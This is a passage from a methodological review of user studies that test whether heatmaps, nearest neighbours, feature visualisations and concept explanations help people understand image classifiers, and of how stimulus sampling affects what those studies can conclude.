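Choosing images by the classifier's errors also raises the share of mislabelled images, as with the kit foxes. Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium ImageNet photographs that people shown nearest neighbours had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable labels. One photograph and its nearest training example clearly showed the same kind of object, but the official label was "missile" and the classifier chose a different one. A participant who accepted the classifier's label was marked wrong for a reasonable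 answer.

Standard automatic scores for heatmaps, which measure how closely a heatmap covers the labelled object, hardly predicted how well people did with the heatmaps. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The researchers calculated these correlations only on photographs that the classifier got right, with about two answers per photograph. With so few answers, people's measured accuracy on each photograph is mostly luck, which would hide all but a strong relationship.

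The researchers also tested 11 machine learning experts on random samples of the ImageNet images. The six shown nearest neighbours scored 76.7%, and the five shown Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. This agrees with the lay results on ImageNet, but with 30 images per expert, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is nearly ten points.

### Moving away from the extremes

Tests of single features have a similar problem, because the query images are usually among those that activate the feature most or least. In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs by how strongly each activated a unit. They set aside the top 180 as reference images and the next 20 as query images, then did the same at the bottom. Every strongly activating query image therefore came from the top 0.02% of the collection.

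They repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme query images. The strongly activating queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, and the weakly activating ones from the matching low percentiles. The reference images still came from the extremes.

People had scored about 80% in the original version with photographs as references. Their accuracy fell sharply at the first step, to the 99th percentile, and continued to fall as the query images became less extreme. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing at the first step. Units that people had found easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level, but the decline was just as clear among those 63 alone.

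The first step, which Zimmermann and colleagues call a small change, is small in percentiles but large in rank. The photograph at the 99th percentile ranks roughly 12,800th, more than 60 times further down than the original query images.

### Is the harder task fair?

Suppose a unit responds strongly to drooping ears and moderately to leather shoes. All nine strong reference images would show ears. If a query image from the 95th percentile showed a shoe, nobody could work out from the references that it was the right answer. A low score would then reflect what the references left out, and would be a poor measure of how well people had understood them.

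Zimmermann and colleagues reply that a unit activated by two separate causes should have two peaks in its distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and concluded that the new query images activate the unit for reasons similar to the old ones.

This defence is weak. The distributions shown come from 15 units in GoogLeNet, whereas the harder test used two other networks. A single peak also does not imply a single cause. Two equally common bell-shaped groups with the same spread merge into one peak whenever their averages are within two standard deviations of each other. A rare group is even harder to see. If shoes appeared in 0.5% of the photographs, they would barely alter the curve.

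The content of the photographs also seems to change as activation falls. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method for naming units automatically and checked the names of some of the clearest units in two networks, including a ResNet-50. The names fitted photographs from the top 0.1% of activations well, but photographs from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things, only slightly related to the names.

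This is almost unavoidable for a specialised unit. Each ImageNet label has about 1,300 training photographs, or 0.1% of the total. Basset hounds would therefore fill only the top 0.1% of a perfect basset hound detector's activations, and the query image at the 99th percentile would show something else, perhaps a bloodhound or a brown sofa.

The harder task therefore tests whether people who have studied a unit's extremes can predict its behaviour on less extreme photographs, and they mostly could not. It is a poor test of whether they have grasped what the reference images have in common. A study could investigate why accuracy was low by drawing reference images from the 99th percentile as well. If accuracy recovered, the choice of references would be the problem. If it stayed low, the unit's moderate responses might have no pattern that people can see.

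Images that activate a unit only moderately matter for understanding a model's decisions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimated that the 100 images that most activate a ResNet-50 unit account for about 1.5% of its total impact on average. Some explanation methods use only those images.

Showing only top images also lets vague descriptions pass. If a unit responds only to basset hounds, the description "animal" still fits all its top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that asking raters whether a description fits the top images measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. Raters would also have to see animals that don't activate the unit to find out that "animal" is too broad.

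### What success at the extremes cannot guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examine the same problem mathematically. The idea behind their proof is simple enough to show with one measurement. Let $x$ be the length of a dog's ears, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and consider two units:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2x-1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

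Both units have their lowest activation for the shortest ears and their highest for the longest, so images of those extremes can't distinguish them. A participant who sees only those images will conclude that each unit responds to long ears, and will correctly answer every question about very long and very short ears. But for a dog with medium-length ears, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1.

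Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. For any unit whose activation varies, and any method a person might use to interpret its most and least activating images, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which that method fails on some image. This is true even if the person only has to say whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase.

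This seems to conflict with the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, whose participants predicted activations well above chance from synthetic images of the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues answer that those participants had an easier task, because each pair of query images also came from the extremes. The participants read the images in a way that worked for those units and pairs, but this does not guarantee success on a random photograph or another unit, and people currently cannot tell in advance which units they will misread.

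The theorem is a worst-case result, so its practical implications are limited. It guarantees that a misleading unit could exist and that people would be wrong about at least one image, but they could still be right about a million others. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how often training produces such units is an open question. They note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why a network could not learn them.

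Researchers deliberately built misleading units by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic visualisation in progress. A unit with this circuit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed something unrelated. Applying this change to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers add that a similar trick could make a unit's top photographs misleading without changing its response to the other 95% of photographs.

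Synthetic images can be a questionable guide even to a network that has not been tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that a label's visualisation produced in an unmodified InceptionV1 with the activity produced by photographs of the same label. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two differed about as much as the activity produced by photographs of unrelated things. Photographs pass this check by definition, but in the harder version of the forced choice, people struggled to generalise from extreme photographs too.

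Researchers can avoid relying on the extremes by drawing images from the whole range. But most photographs barely activate any given feature, so a random draw would need a great many answers to include enough that do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which draws the more informative images more often and corrects for this by weighting the answers. If an image has probability $p(x)$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ in the study, its answer has weight $p(x)/q(x)$. This cut the cost of having people rate descriptions of units by a factor of about 30, and a better way of combining several people's ratings cut the number needed by a further factor of about five. The correction works on the same principle as reweighting the six bins, and in both cases a few careless answers can decide the result if they are about an image with a large weight.

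## Artificial datasets and planted shortcuts

If a participant in the hound study says that the classifier relies on the ears, nobody can tell whether the answer is right. Ears, colouring, collars and lawns all varied together in the training photographs, and the team doesn't know which of them the classifier uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world datasets, because it depends on what a particular network has learned.

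Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. They can plant a misleading cue in the training photographs, render artificial images, or replace the model with a known rule that simulates its decisions.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) planted a cue through their choice of photographs. They trained a simple classifier on 20 hand-picked images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

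The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's decisions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations, which showed the regions that most influenced each decision, and answered the questions again.

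| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look, or from the hint that a repeated question gives. These effects probably don't explain why 13 more students named the snow. A more serious problem is that no students judged a classifier that ignored the background, so a student who always blames the background would have passed this test.

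Colin and colleagues later turned the husky and wolf task into a prediction test with a proper comparison group, and heatmaps helped there too.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

An engineer checking a real classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

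Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model will use it, so they measured its effect. For a cue $c$ planted in the images with label $j$, the spurious score is

$$S = P\left(f(x_{+c}) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue and $x_{+c}$ is the same image with the cue added. Suppose the hound team had put red collars on its basset hounds. It could paste a collar onto 100 dogs that the classifier labels "bloodhound", and if 90 of them became "basset hound", the score would be 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

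They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and only some knew that the classifier might have learned a shortcut. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a decision, or scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a label responds to a concept, but the user has to choose the concept and supply example images of it. The table gives the median ratings.

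| | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about shortcuts, because those people did not clearly reject the faulty model. Among people who had been told, only those with TCAV rejected it.

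The medians also allow a milder interpretation. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating for the shortcut model was one point below that for the normal model, whether or not people had been warned. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both models. So the explanations may have made unwarned people somewhat more wary of the shortcut model, though not enough to reject it. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support a stronger conclusion.

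Asking people whether they would recommend a model is also an indirect way to measure whether they have found a shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Unknown shortcuts are likely to be hard to find. A heatmap can highlight a tag only on an image that has one, so an engineer who checks ordinary images may see nothing odd. With TCAV, somebody has to think of tags before they can test for them. A blurred background is even harder to identify as a shortcut, because a heatmap that highlights the background does not show that the model relies on the blur.

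Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for dog photographs that contained the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across four heatmap methods, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. Areas that are blank in both maps count as similar, which may inflate both ranges, but someone looking at these heatmaps would have had trouble telling the two kinds of model apart. The difference was clearer on X-rays of hands, where the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the first kind of model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the second. The missing comparison in the husky study matters because a heatmap that highlights a suspicious cue does not prove that the model uses it.

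*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing every type of explanation. A high score would mean the explanation contains the necessary information, but people could still overlook it.

The instructions participants receive change what a study tests. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions described the wolf and snow example before participants looked for misleading concepts. Success in this study would show that people can recognise a kind of fault they have just read about, which is easier than discovering one unprompted.

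### Two abstract animals

Photographs with a planted cue still contain many other uncontrolled cues, and participants bring their own ideas about the objects. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to predict a horse detector's output, for example, some reasoned about riding equipment. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds gives more control, but a dog in a bamboo forest looks so strange that people immediately suspect the background.

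*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduces a program that renders two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. Researchers can separately set the animal's colour, posture and position, the roundness of its blocks, and the background colour.

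In a pilot, 30 people with academic degrees studied a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output and judged which patterns it used. The leg position was the main cue, and 83% of participants found it. Fewer noticed the two planted biases, colour (43%) and rotation (47%). The researchers wanted biases that were about this hard to find, so that a better explanation could raise these rates.

Sixt and colleagues used the generator for a larger study with a different set of biases. Leg position ranged from 0 to 1, with Peekies at 0.52 or below and Stretchies at 0.48 or above. Between 0.48 and 0.52, leg position did not distinguish the two animals, so a classifier could benefit from using another feature. In this range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape was also biased. It correlated with leg position where the legs already identified the animal, but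 added no information between 0.48 and 0.52. Background and posture were unrelated to the label.

To find out what the trained network had actually learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how its output moved.

| Attribute changed | Decisions that flipped | Median change in score | Share of the change that the attribute explains ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
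| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

The correct answers in the study were that legs, colour and shape are relevant, while background and posture are not. The $R^2$ column supports this, because changing the shape shifted the score in a consistent direction and changing the posture did not. By the other two measures, though, posture mattered about as much as shape, so a participant who called posture relevant had a defensible answer. Researchers have to decide what "relevant" means even when they have complete control over the images.

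### A simple grid against two explanations

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and gave each of them one of three displays, all with 50 images:

- The baseline was a grid of ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". It needs nothing but the model's outputs.
- The counterfactual display showed altered versions of an animal along each row, from one label to the other. The network was invertible, which means that it can turn its internal features back into an image. It computes the score as $w^\top z + b$ from features $z$, so adding $\alpha w$ to the features raises the score by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$, and running the network backwards shows what the changed animal looks like.
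- The concept display showed groups of images that shared a recurring pattern of network activity, with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. After removing people whose written answers suggested copying or a serious misunderstanding, the researchers analysed 192 responses.

| Correct answers | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
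|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly beat the grid overall. They helped people find the legs and the colour, but made people worse at judging the background because the altered images also changed it slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twelve participants noticed a change in the background and concluded that the background was relevant. The researchers could trace this error to the display only because they knew the correct answer.

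The 3.7-point overall advantage may also overstate the benefit of counterfactuals. The final exclusions removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the baseline group. If the people who struggled most with a display were more likely to be removed, the remaining scores for the harder displays are too high.

People who saw concepts did far worse than guessing. Calling every attribute relevant would have scored 60%, and calling every attribute irrelevant would have scored 40%. These participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. They were confused when the highlight covered the whole animal, where colour, shape and posture overlap.

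The study did not test heatmaps. Its main lesson for other designs is that a sorted set of decisions is a hard baseline to beat, and many studies of planted shortcuts have not included one.

### Setting the accuracy of a heatmap

The explanations in all of these studies came from real methods, so their accuracy varied along with their other properties. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026), controlled accuracy by simulating both the classifier and the heatmaps.

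The stimuli were line plots of artificial time series, not images. Each line wandered at random for 200 points and included, at a random position, a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B). The random part produced similar shapes, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. Across the four conditions, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the actual peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 plots with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's label for 20 more. They could see the heatmap throughout, but it didn't reveal the label, because peaks and valleys were equally likely at any position.

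| Overlap with the true region | Labels predicted correctly | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%. Between 100% and 85% overlap, it could have fallen by anything from zero to nearly 15 points. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, because reducing overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy at 70% overlap was already so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it could not fall much further.

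Even in the 100% condition, where the heatmaps were perfect, only 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the labels, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule. Every group saw heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the poor ones were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

Baer and colleagues avoided images because people can use what they know about a pictured object to make up for a bad explanation. This makes the effect of accuracy easier to isolate, but the percentages do not apply to photographs. A viewer may still guess that a heatmap slightly off a basset hound's ear is meant to mark the ear, but may learn the wrong rule if a heatmap shifts from a bird's beak to its eye. The geometry also differs. A highlighted stretch of a line must shift by 30% of its length to leave a 70% overlap, but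 a square patch on an image only has to shift by about 16% of its width both horizontally and vertically. The experiment does show that inaccurate highlighting can ruin people's predictions when they have no other information to rely on. How much inaccuracy people tolerate in a heatmap on a photograph would have to be tested separately.

### Does failure on simple images predict failure on photographs?

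Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on Two4Two would probably also do poorly on natural images whose features overlap in space. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels on a Peeky, much as cues to race and gender do on a face, and real photographs add complications.

The argument is convincing when a method fails because its explanations cannot show the necessary information. Highlighting, for example, shows where the cue is but not what it is, and more realistic animals would not change that. But a method can fail on artificial images for other reasons.

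CRAFT, the concept method from Fel and colleagues, finds its concepts in much the same way as the method in the Two4Two study, yet it helped people in its original tests with huskies and wolves and with leaves. These successes rule out the broad claim that a type of explanation which fails on simple images must also fail on natural ones. They do not contradict Sixt and colleagues' claim as worded, since snow does not overlap with a wolf, and CRAFT did fail on the two foxes, whose distinguishing features may well overlap.

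The version of a method also matters. In the Two4Two study, none of the concepts had a correlation above 0.34 with the network's output. CRAFT ranks its concepts by how much changing them alters the output, so its users may have seen more informative concepts. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the tasks also differed and Geng and colleagues' later rerun of CRAFT on huskies and wolves found no benefit.

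Removing prior knowledge can put an explanation at a disadvantage, because a crop showing a saw blade means something to almost everyone but a crop of a rendered block does not. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) makes the related theoretical argument that, without assumptions about human intuition, explanations may help people learn where a model draws the line between labels but cannot help them work out the right answer or spot the model's errors. An explanation could therefore fail to reveal errors on abstract animals but still reveal them on photographs of dogs. This objection applies less to Two4Two, which tests whether people can identify what the model uses, than it would to an artificial test of error detection.

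Some artificial images are also deliberately made unusually hard. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, and makes some of them tiny to challenge methods that produce coarse heatmaps. A method that misses those shapes may still do well on photos with one large subject, such as a portrait of a dog.

### What success on a planted shortcut predicts

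Success on a planted-shortcut test may transfer even less reliably than failure. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found the most consistent benefits when people had to detect a bug or bias. Heatmaps did not help people understand why a model confused similar classes. A typical planted shortcut, such as snow or a tag, is a single visible thing away from the object. A heatmap can point to it, so tests built on such shortcuts favour heatmaps.

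Müller describes an exception even within bias detection, a study in which heatmaps did not always let people tell whether a model relied on the picture or on a caption printed on it. In interviews, some AI experts stopped looking for problems after finding one. Stopping early rarely hurts participants' performance in planted-shortcut studies, because these usually contain only one shortcut, whereas real classifiers may have several. *DEXTER* (2025) reports that none of the five most important features for the label "dog sled" in one ImageNet network included a sled.

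### The trade between control and realism

| Design | What researchers know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked photographs, as in the husky study | Which background goes with which label | Control over everything else in the picture |
| A cue added to photographs, as in Adebayo and colleagues' study | How often adding the cue changes the decision | Photographs that look untouched, and knowledge of the other cues |
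| Rendered animals, as in Two4Two | How the output responds to each attribute | Familiar objects and the knowledge people have of them |
| Simulated decisions, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment | The exact rule and the error in each heatmap | A trained network that makes its own mistakes |

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses rendered birds instead of abstract blocks. Its artificial species are made from parts such as beaks and wings, and researchers can intervene on a part to see how the model responds. The paper compares this approach to controlled laboratory research. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) singles out the intervention-based approach because it ties the correct answer closely to the model's decision process, which a label rule written in advance cannot guarantee.

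*PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta and two Canadian institutions, offers photorealistic scenes that researchers can still control. It is meant for training and evaluating vision models, but the same approach would suit a user study. The hound team could render the same basset hound with and without a red collar, on grass and on carpet, and know exactly what had changed. The team would still need some real photographs to check that a classifier trained on rendered dogs uses the same cues as one trained on real dogs, and that people understand both classifiers equally well.

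## From standard benchmarks to other settings

If the hound study finds its six-point gain, the team will know that 100 online adults with heatmaps predicted one ResNet-50's decisions on 20 dog photographs better than 100 adults without them. The team wants to conclude that heatmaps help people understand vision models, but that requires four further inferences, each of which can fail even if the other three hold.

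| Inference | Premise it needs | Design that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| To other images of the same dataset | The 20 photographs are a fair sample, and the gain does not hang on a few of them | Many photographs, chosen by a stated rule, with different sets for different people |
| To other datasets | The new images offer similar cues, and people know about as much about them | The same task and explanation on several datasets |
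| To other models | Other classifiers rely on cues that the explanation conveys equally well | Several separately trained networks, tested on the same images |
| To other users and uses | The intended users know and need much the same as the participants did | The intended users, doing their own job |

An ordinary significance test supports none of the four, because it only indicates whether the gain would probably reappear with other adults from the same recruitment site, tested with the same photographs and network.

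### Why more participants do not help with new photographs

Heatmaps rarely help equally with every image. Shen and Huang's lowered accuracy by 18 points on two kinds of error and raised it slightly on others. To see what such variation does to a study, write the score of person $i$ on photograph $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \beta + p_i + q_j + (g + s_j)\,E_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, $p_i$ is the person's ability, $q_j$ is how easy photograph $j$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is luck. $E_i$ is 1 for people who saw heatmaps and 0 for the rest. The team wants to know $g$, the average gain over all the photographs it might have used. The gain on photograph $j$ differs from that average by $s_j$.

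Both groups see the same photographs, so $q_j$ cancels out when the team compares them. But $s_j$ affects only the heatmap group, so it stays. With $n$ people per group and $m$ photographs, the standard error of the estimated gain is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

where $\tau$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $s_j$, $p_i$ and $e_{ij}$. Only the last two terms shrink as $n$ grows. If the gain varies by 10 points across photographs and the team uses 20 of them, the first term alone contributes 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. The standard error cannot fall below that however many people take part.

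The table applies the formula to three versions of the hound study. It assumes that people's ability varies by 5 points and that they are right about 63% of the time. A false alarm is a result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level even though the average gain over all photographs is zero.

| Design | Standard error if the team ignores $s_j$ | Standard error for new photographs | Chance of a false alarm |
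|---|---|---|---|
| 20 photographs, 100 people per group | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 24% |
| 20 photographs, 1,000 people per group | 0.5 points | 2.3 points | 65% |
| 200 photographs in ten sets of 20, 100 people per group | 1.7 points | 1.8 points | 7% |

If everyone sees the same 20 photographs, recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 barely improves the estimate. It also makes a false positive much more likely, because a gain that may be specific to those photographs can become highly statistically significant. Spreading the original 200 people over more photographs, with each person still answering 20 questions, is far more effective and almost eliminates the problem.

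The same reasoning applies to the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which found a gain of 5.6 points using 14 test photographs. If that gain also had a standard deviation of 10 points across photographs, the choice of photographs alone would contribute a standard error of 2.7 points. A p-value of 0.045 that reflected only differences between people would then rise to about 0.15 if the claim were extended to new photographs.

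### What psychologists learned about stimuli

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in studies of words. An experimenter would show people 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find a difference, and conclude that it held for nouns and verbs in general. Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) is the classic reference, and its name for the error is still used. An effect is fixed when the tested values are the only ones of interest. Wolsiefer explains in an article on tests of implicit attitudes that results from an analysis that treats stimuli as fixed generalize to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

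Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found in simulations that false-positive rates could, in extreme cases, reach at least ten times the intended rate, which would turn 5% into 50% or more.

The standard remedy is to treat both people and stimuli as random samples from larger populations. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) explains how to do this with mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation at once. The equation for the hound study is a simple mixed model. Fitting it gives a standard error that includes $s_j$, provided that the study has enough photographs to estimate how much the gain varies between them.

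Other fields were slow to treat both people and stimuli as samples. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-scanning experiments and judged that 63 had used several stimuli to support a conclusion about a wider class. They knew of no experiment in their field that had treated both as samples. When they reanalysed existing data, they found that the usual methods had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets.

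Simulations by Westfall and colleagues show the same pattern as the hound table. With moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation shrank the standardised effect by 17% when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 people saw 16 stimuli. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary analysis is correct if every participant gets a completely different set of stimuli. This is often easy to arrange in an online study of image classifiers, because a benchmark supplies thousands of test photographs and a program can make a heatmap for each.

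Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that papers recommending dozens or hundreds of stimuli give little attention to how researchers should choose them and tend to assume that any sample is representative. It argues that the main aim should be internal validity, meaning that the stimuli have their effect for the reason the researchers think.

This is a strong objection for tests of understanding. A mixed model will calculate a standard error for 20 hand-picked photographs, but it then applies only to the kind of photographs that person tends to pick. Random sampling, however, may produce few photographs that separate rival rules, as one of a basset hound on a carpet might.

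But the two aims are compatible. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), argue that using too few stimuli can also leave it unclear what an experiment has manipulated. If the hound team uses one photograph of a basset hound on a carpet, and the dog also faces away from the camera, nobody can tell whether the carpet or the pose misled participants. In 30 such photographs, the poses would vary but every dog would still be on a carpet. So it is sensible to pick the kinds of image that separate rival rules and then sample many images of each kind.

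### Networks as a sample

The same calculation applies when generalizing to other models. If the gain has a standard deviation of 8 points across classifiers, the standard error for the average classifier is at least 4 points in a study of four classifiers and at least 2 points in a study of 16.

Almost no study with human participants uses as many as 16 networks. The experiment on single units comes closest, with nine. The design that fixes the inference about images would work here too. The hound team could train 20 networks and assign five people per group to each, using the same 200 participants. They would learn very little about any one network but get a usable estimate of the average gain.

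It is harder to say what population the 20 networks represent. If they were 20 retrained copies of ResNet-50, the result would apply to ResNet-50s trained on Stanford Dogs. As Re Depaolini and Hasson found with their heatmaps, copies of one architecture are much more alike than different architectures are, so testing only copies would make the gain look steadier than it is. A mix of architectures is better, but public networks are not a random sample. Many were trained on ImageNet and have components in common. The team should therefore state which families of networks it sampled, as medical researchers report the ages of their patients.

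### What is odd about the benchmarks

ImageNet, CUB and Stanford Dogs differ from the images on which people will use a classifier in several ways that affect a prediction test, so results on these benchmarks may not hold for other datasets.

The content of a standard benchmark affects what its total score measures. Of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 120 are dog breeds, so a random draw of 20 validation photographs contains two or three dogs on average. Participants can recognise most of the other objects but often can't tell the breeds apart, so a total score for ImageNet combines two quite different tests, in proportions that the designers of a 2012 contest chose for other purposes. Nguyen and colleagues' separate results for ImageNet and Stanford Dogs give an idea of how much the mix can affect scores.

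Label errors are another problem because they differ between datasets. ImageNet's are concentrated in some categories, such as kit fox, and a hospital's archive or a factory's camera images will have different errors.

Ordinary photographs hide differences between human and machine vision. In a photograph of a cat, the outline, fur and whiskers all indicate the same answer. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that a network could in principle recognise ImageNet's objects from texture alone. People who think a classifier relies on shape and people who think it relies on texture would then make the same predictions for nearly every benchmark photograph. To distinguish these beliefs, researchers need to add images in which shape and texture conflict.

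### Silhouettes, crosses and fragments

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in the journal *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared how well people and more than 200 networks recognized them. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others kept only the texture, such as fur with no outline. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed its overall shape.

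No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on images with text came closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue.

In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most of the networks failed. Their answers for cats and butterflies included "crossword puzzle", "window grille" and "chain mail" (Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

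Related experiments had similar results. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture. When the pictures had no shading to convey depth, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, and five leading networks chose it in 35% on average. People were told whether to go by shape or by texture, and the networks were not. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the networks chose either the right shape or the right texture in only 61% of trials. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke objects' outlines into disconnected pieces. Fifty people remained highly accurate with few pieces left, while most of the more than one thousand models tested performed near chance on heavily fragmented objects.

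These experiments show that a familiar baseline, in which participants assume that the classifier will give the same answer they would, would fail on unusual images. For a cat made of crosses, they would answer "cat" and nearly always be wrong. The experiments do not show that explanations fail on such images, because none of them asked people to predict a network's answer.

It is hard to guess whether an explanation would then help more or less. It has more room to help because the baseline is lower, and someone who had learned from earlier examples that a classifier relies on surface pattern might even predict "chain mail". But heatmaps don't show whether a classifier uses the shape of a cat's face or its fur, so people who had studied heatmaps could score perfectly on ordinary photographs and have no idea what to expect from the crosses.

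### Images that the web does not contain

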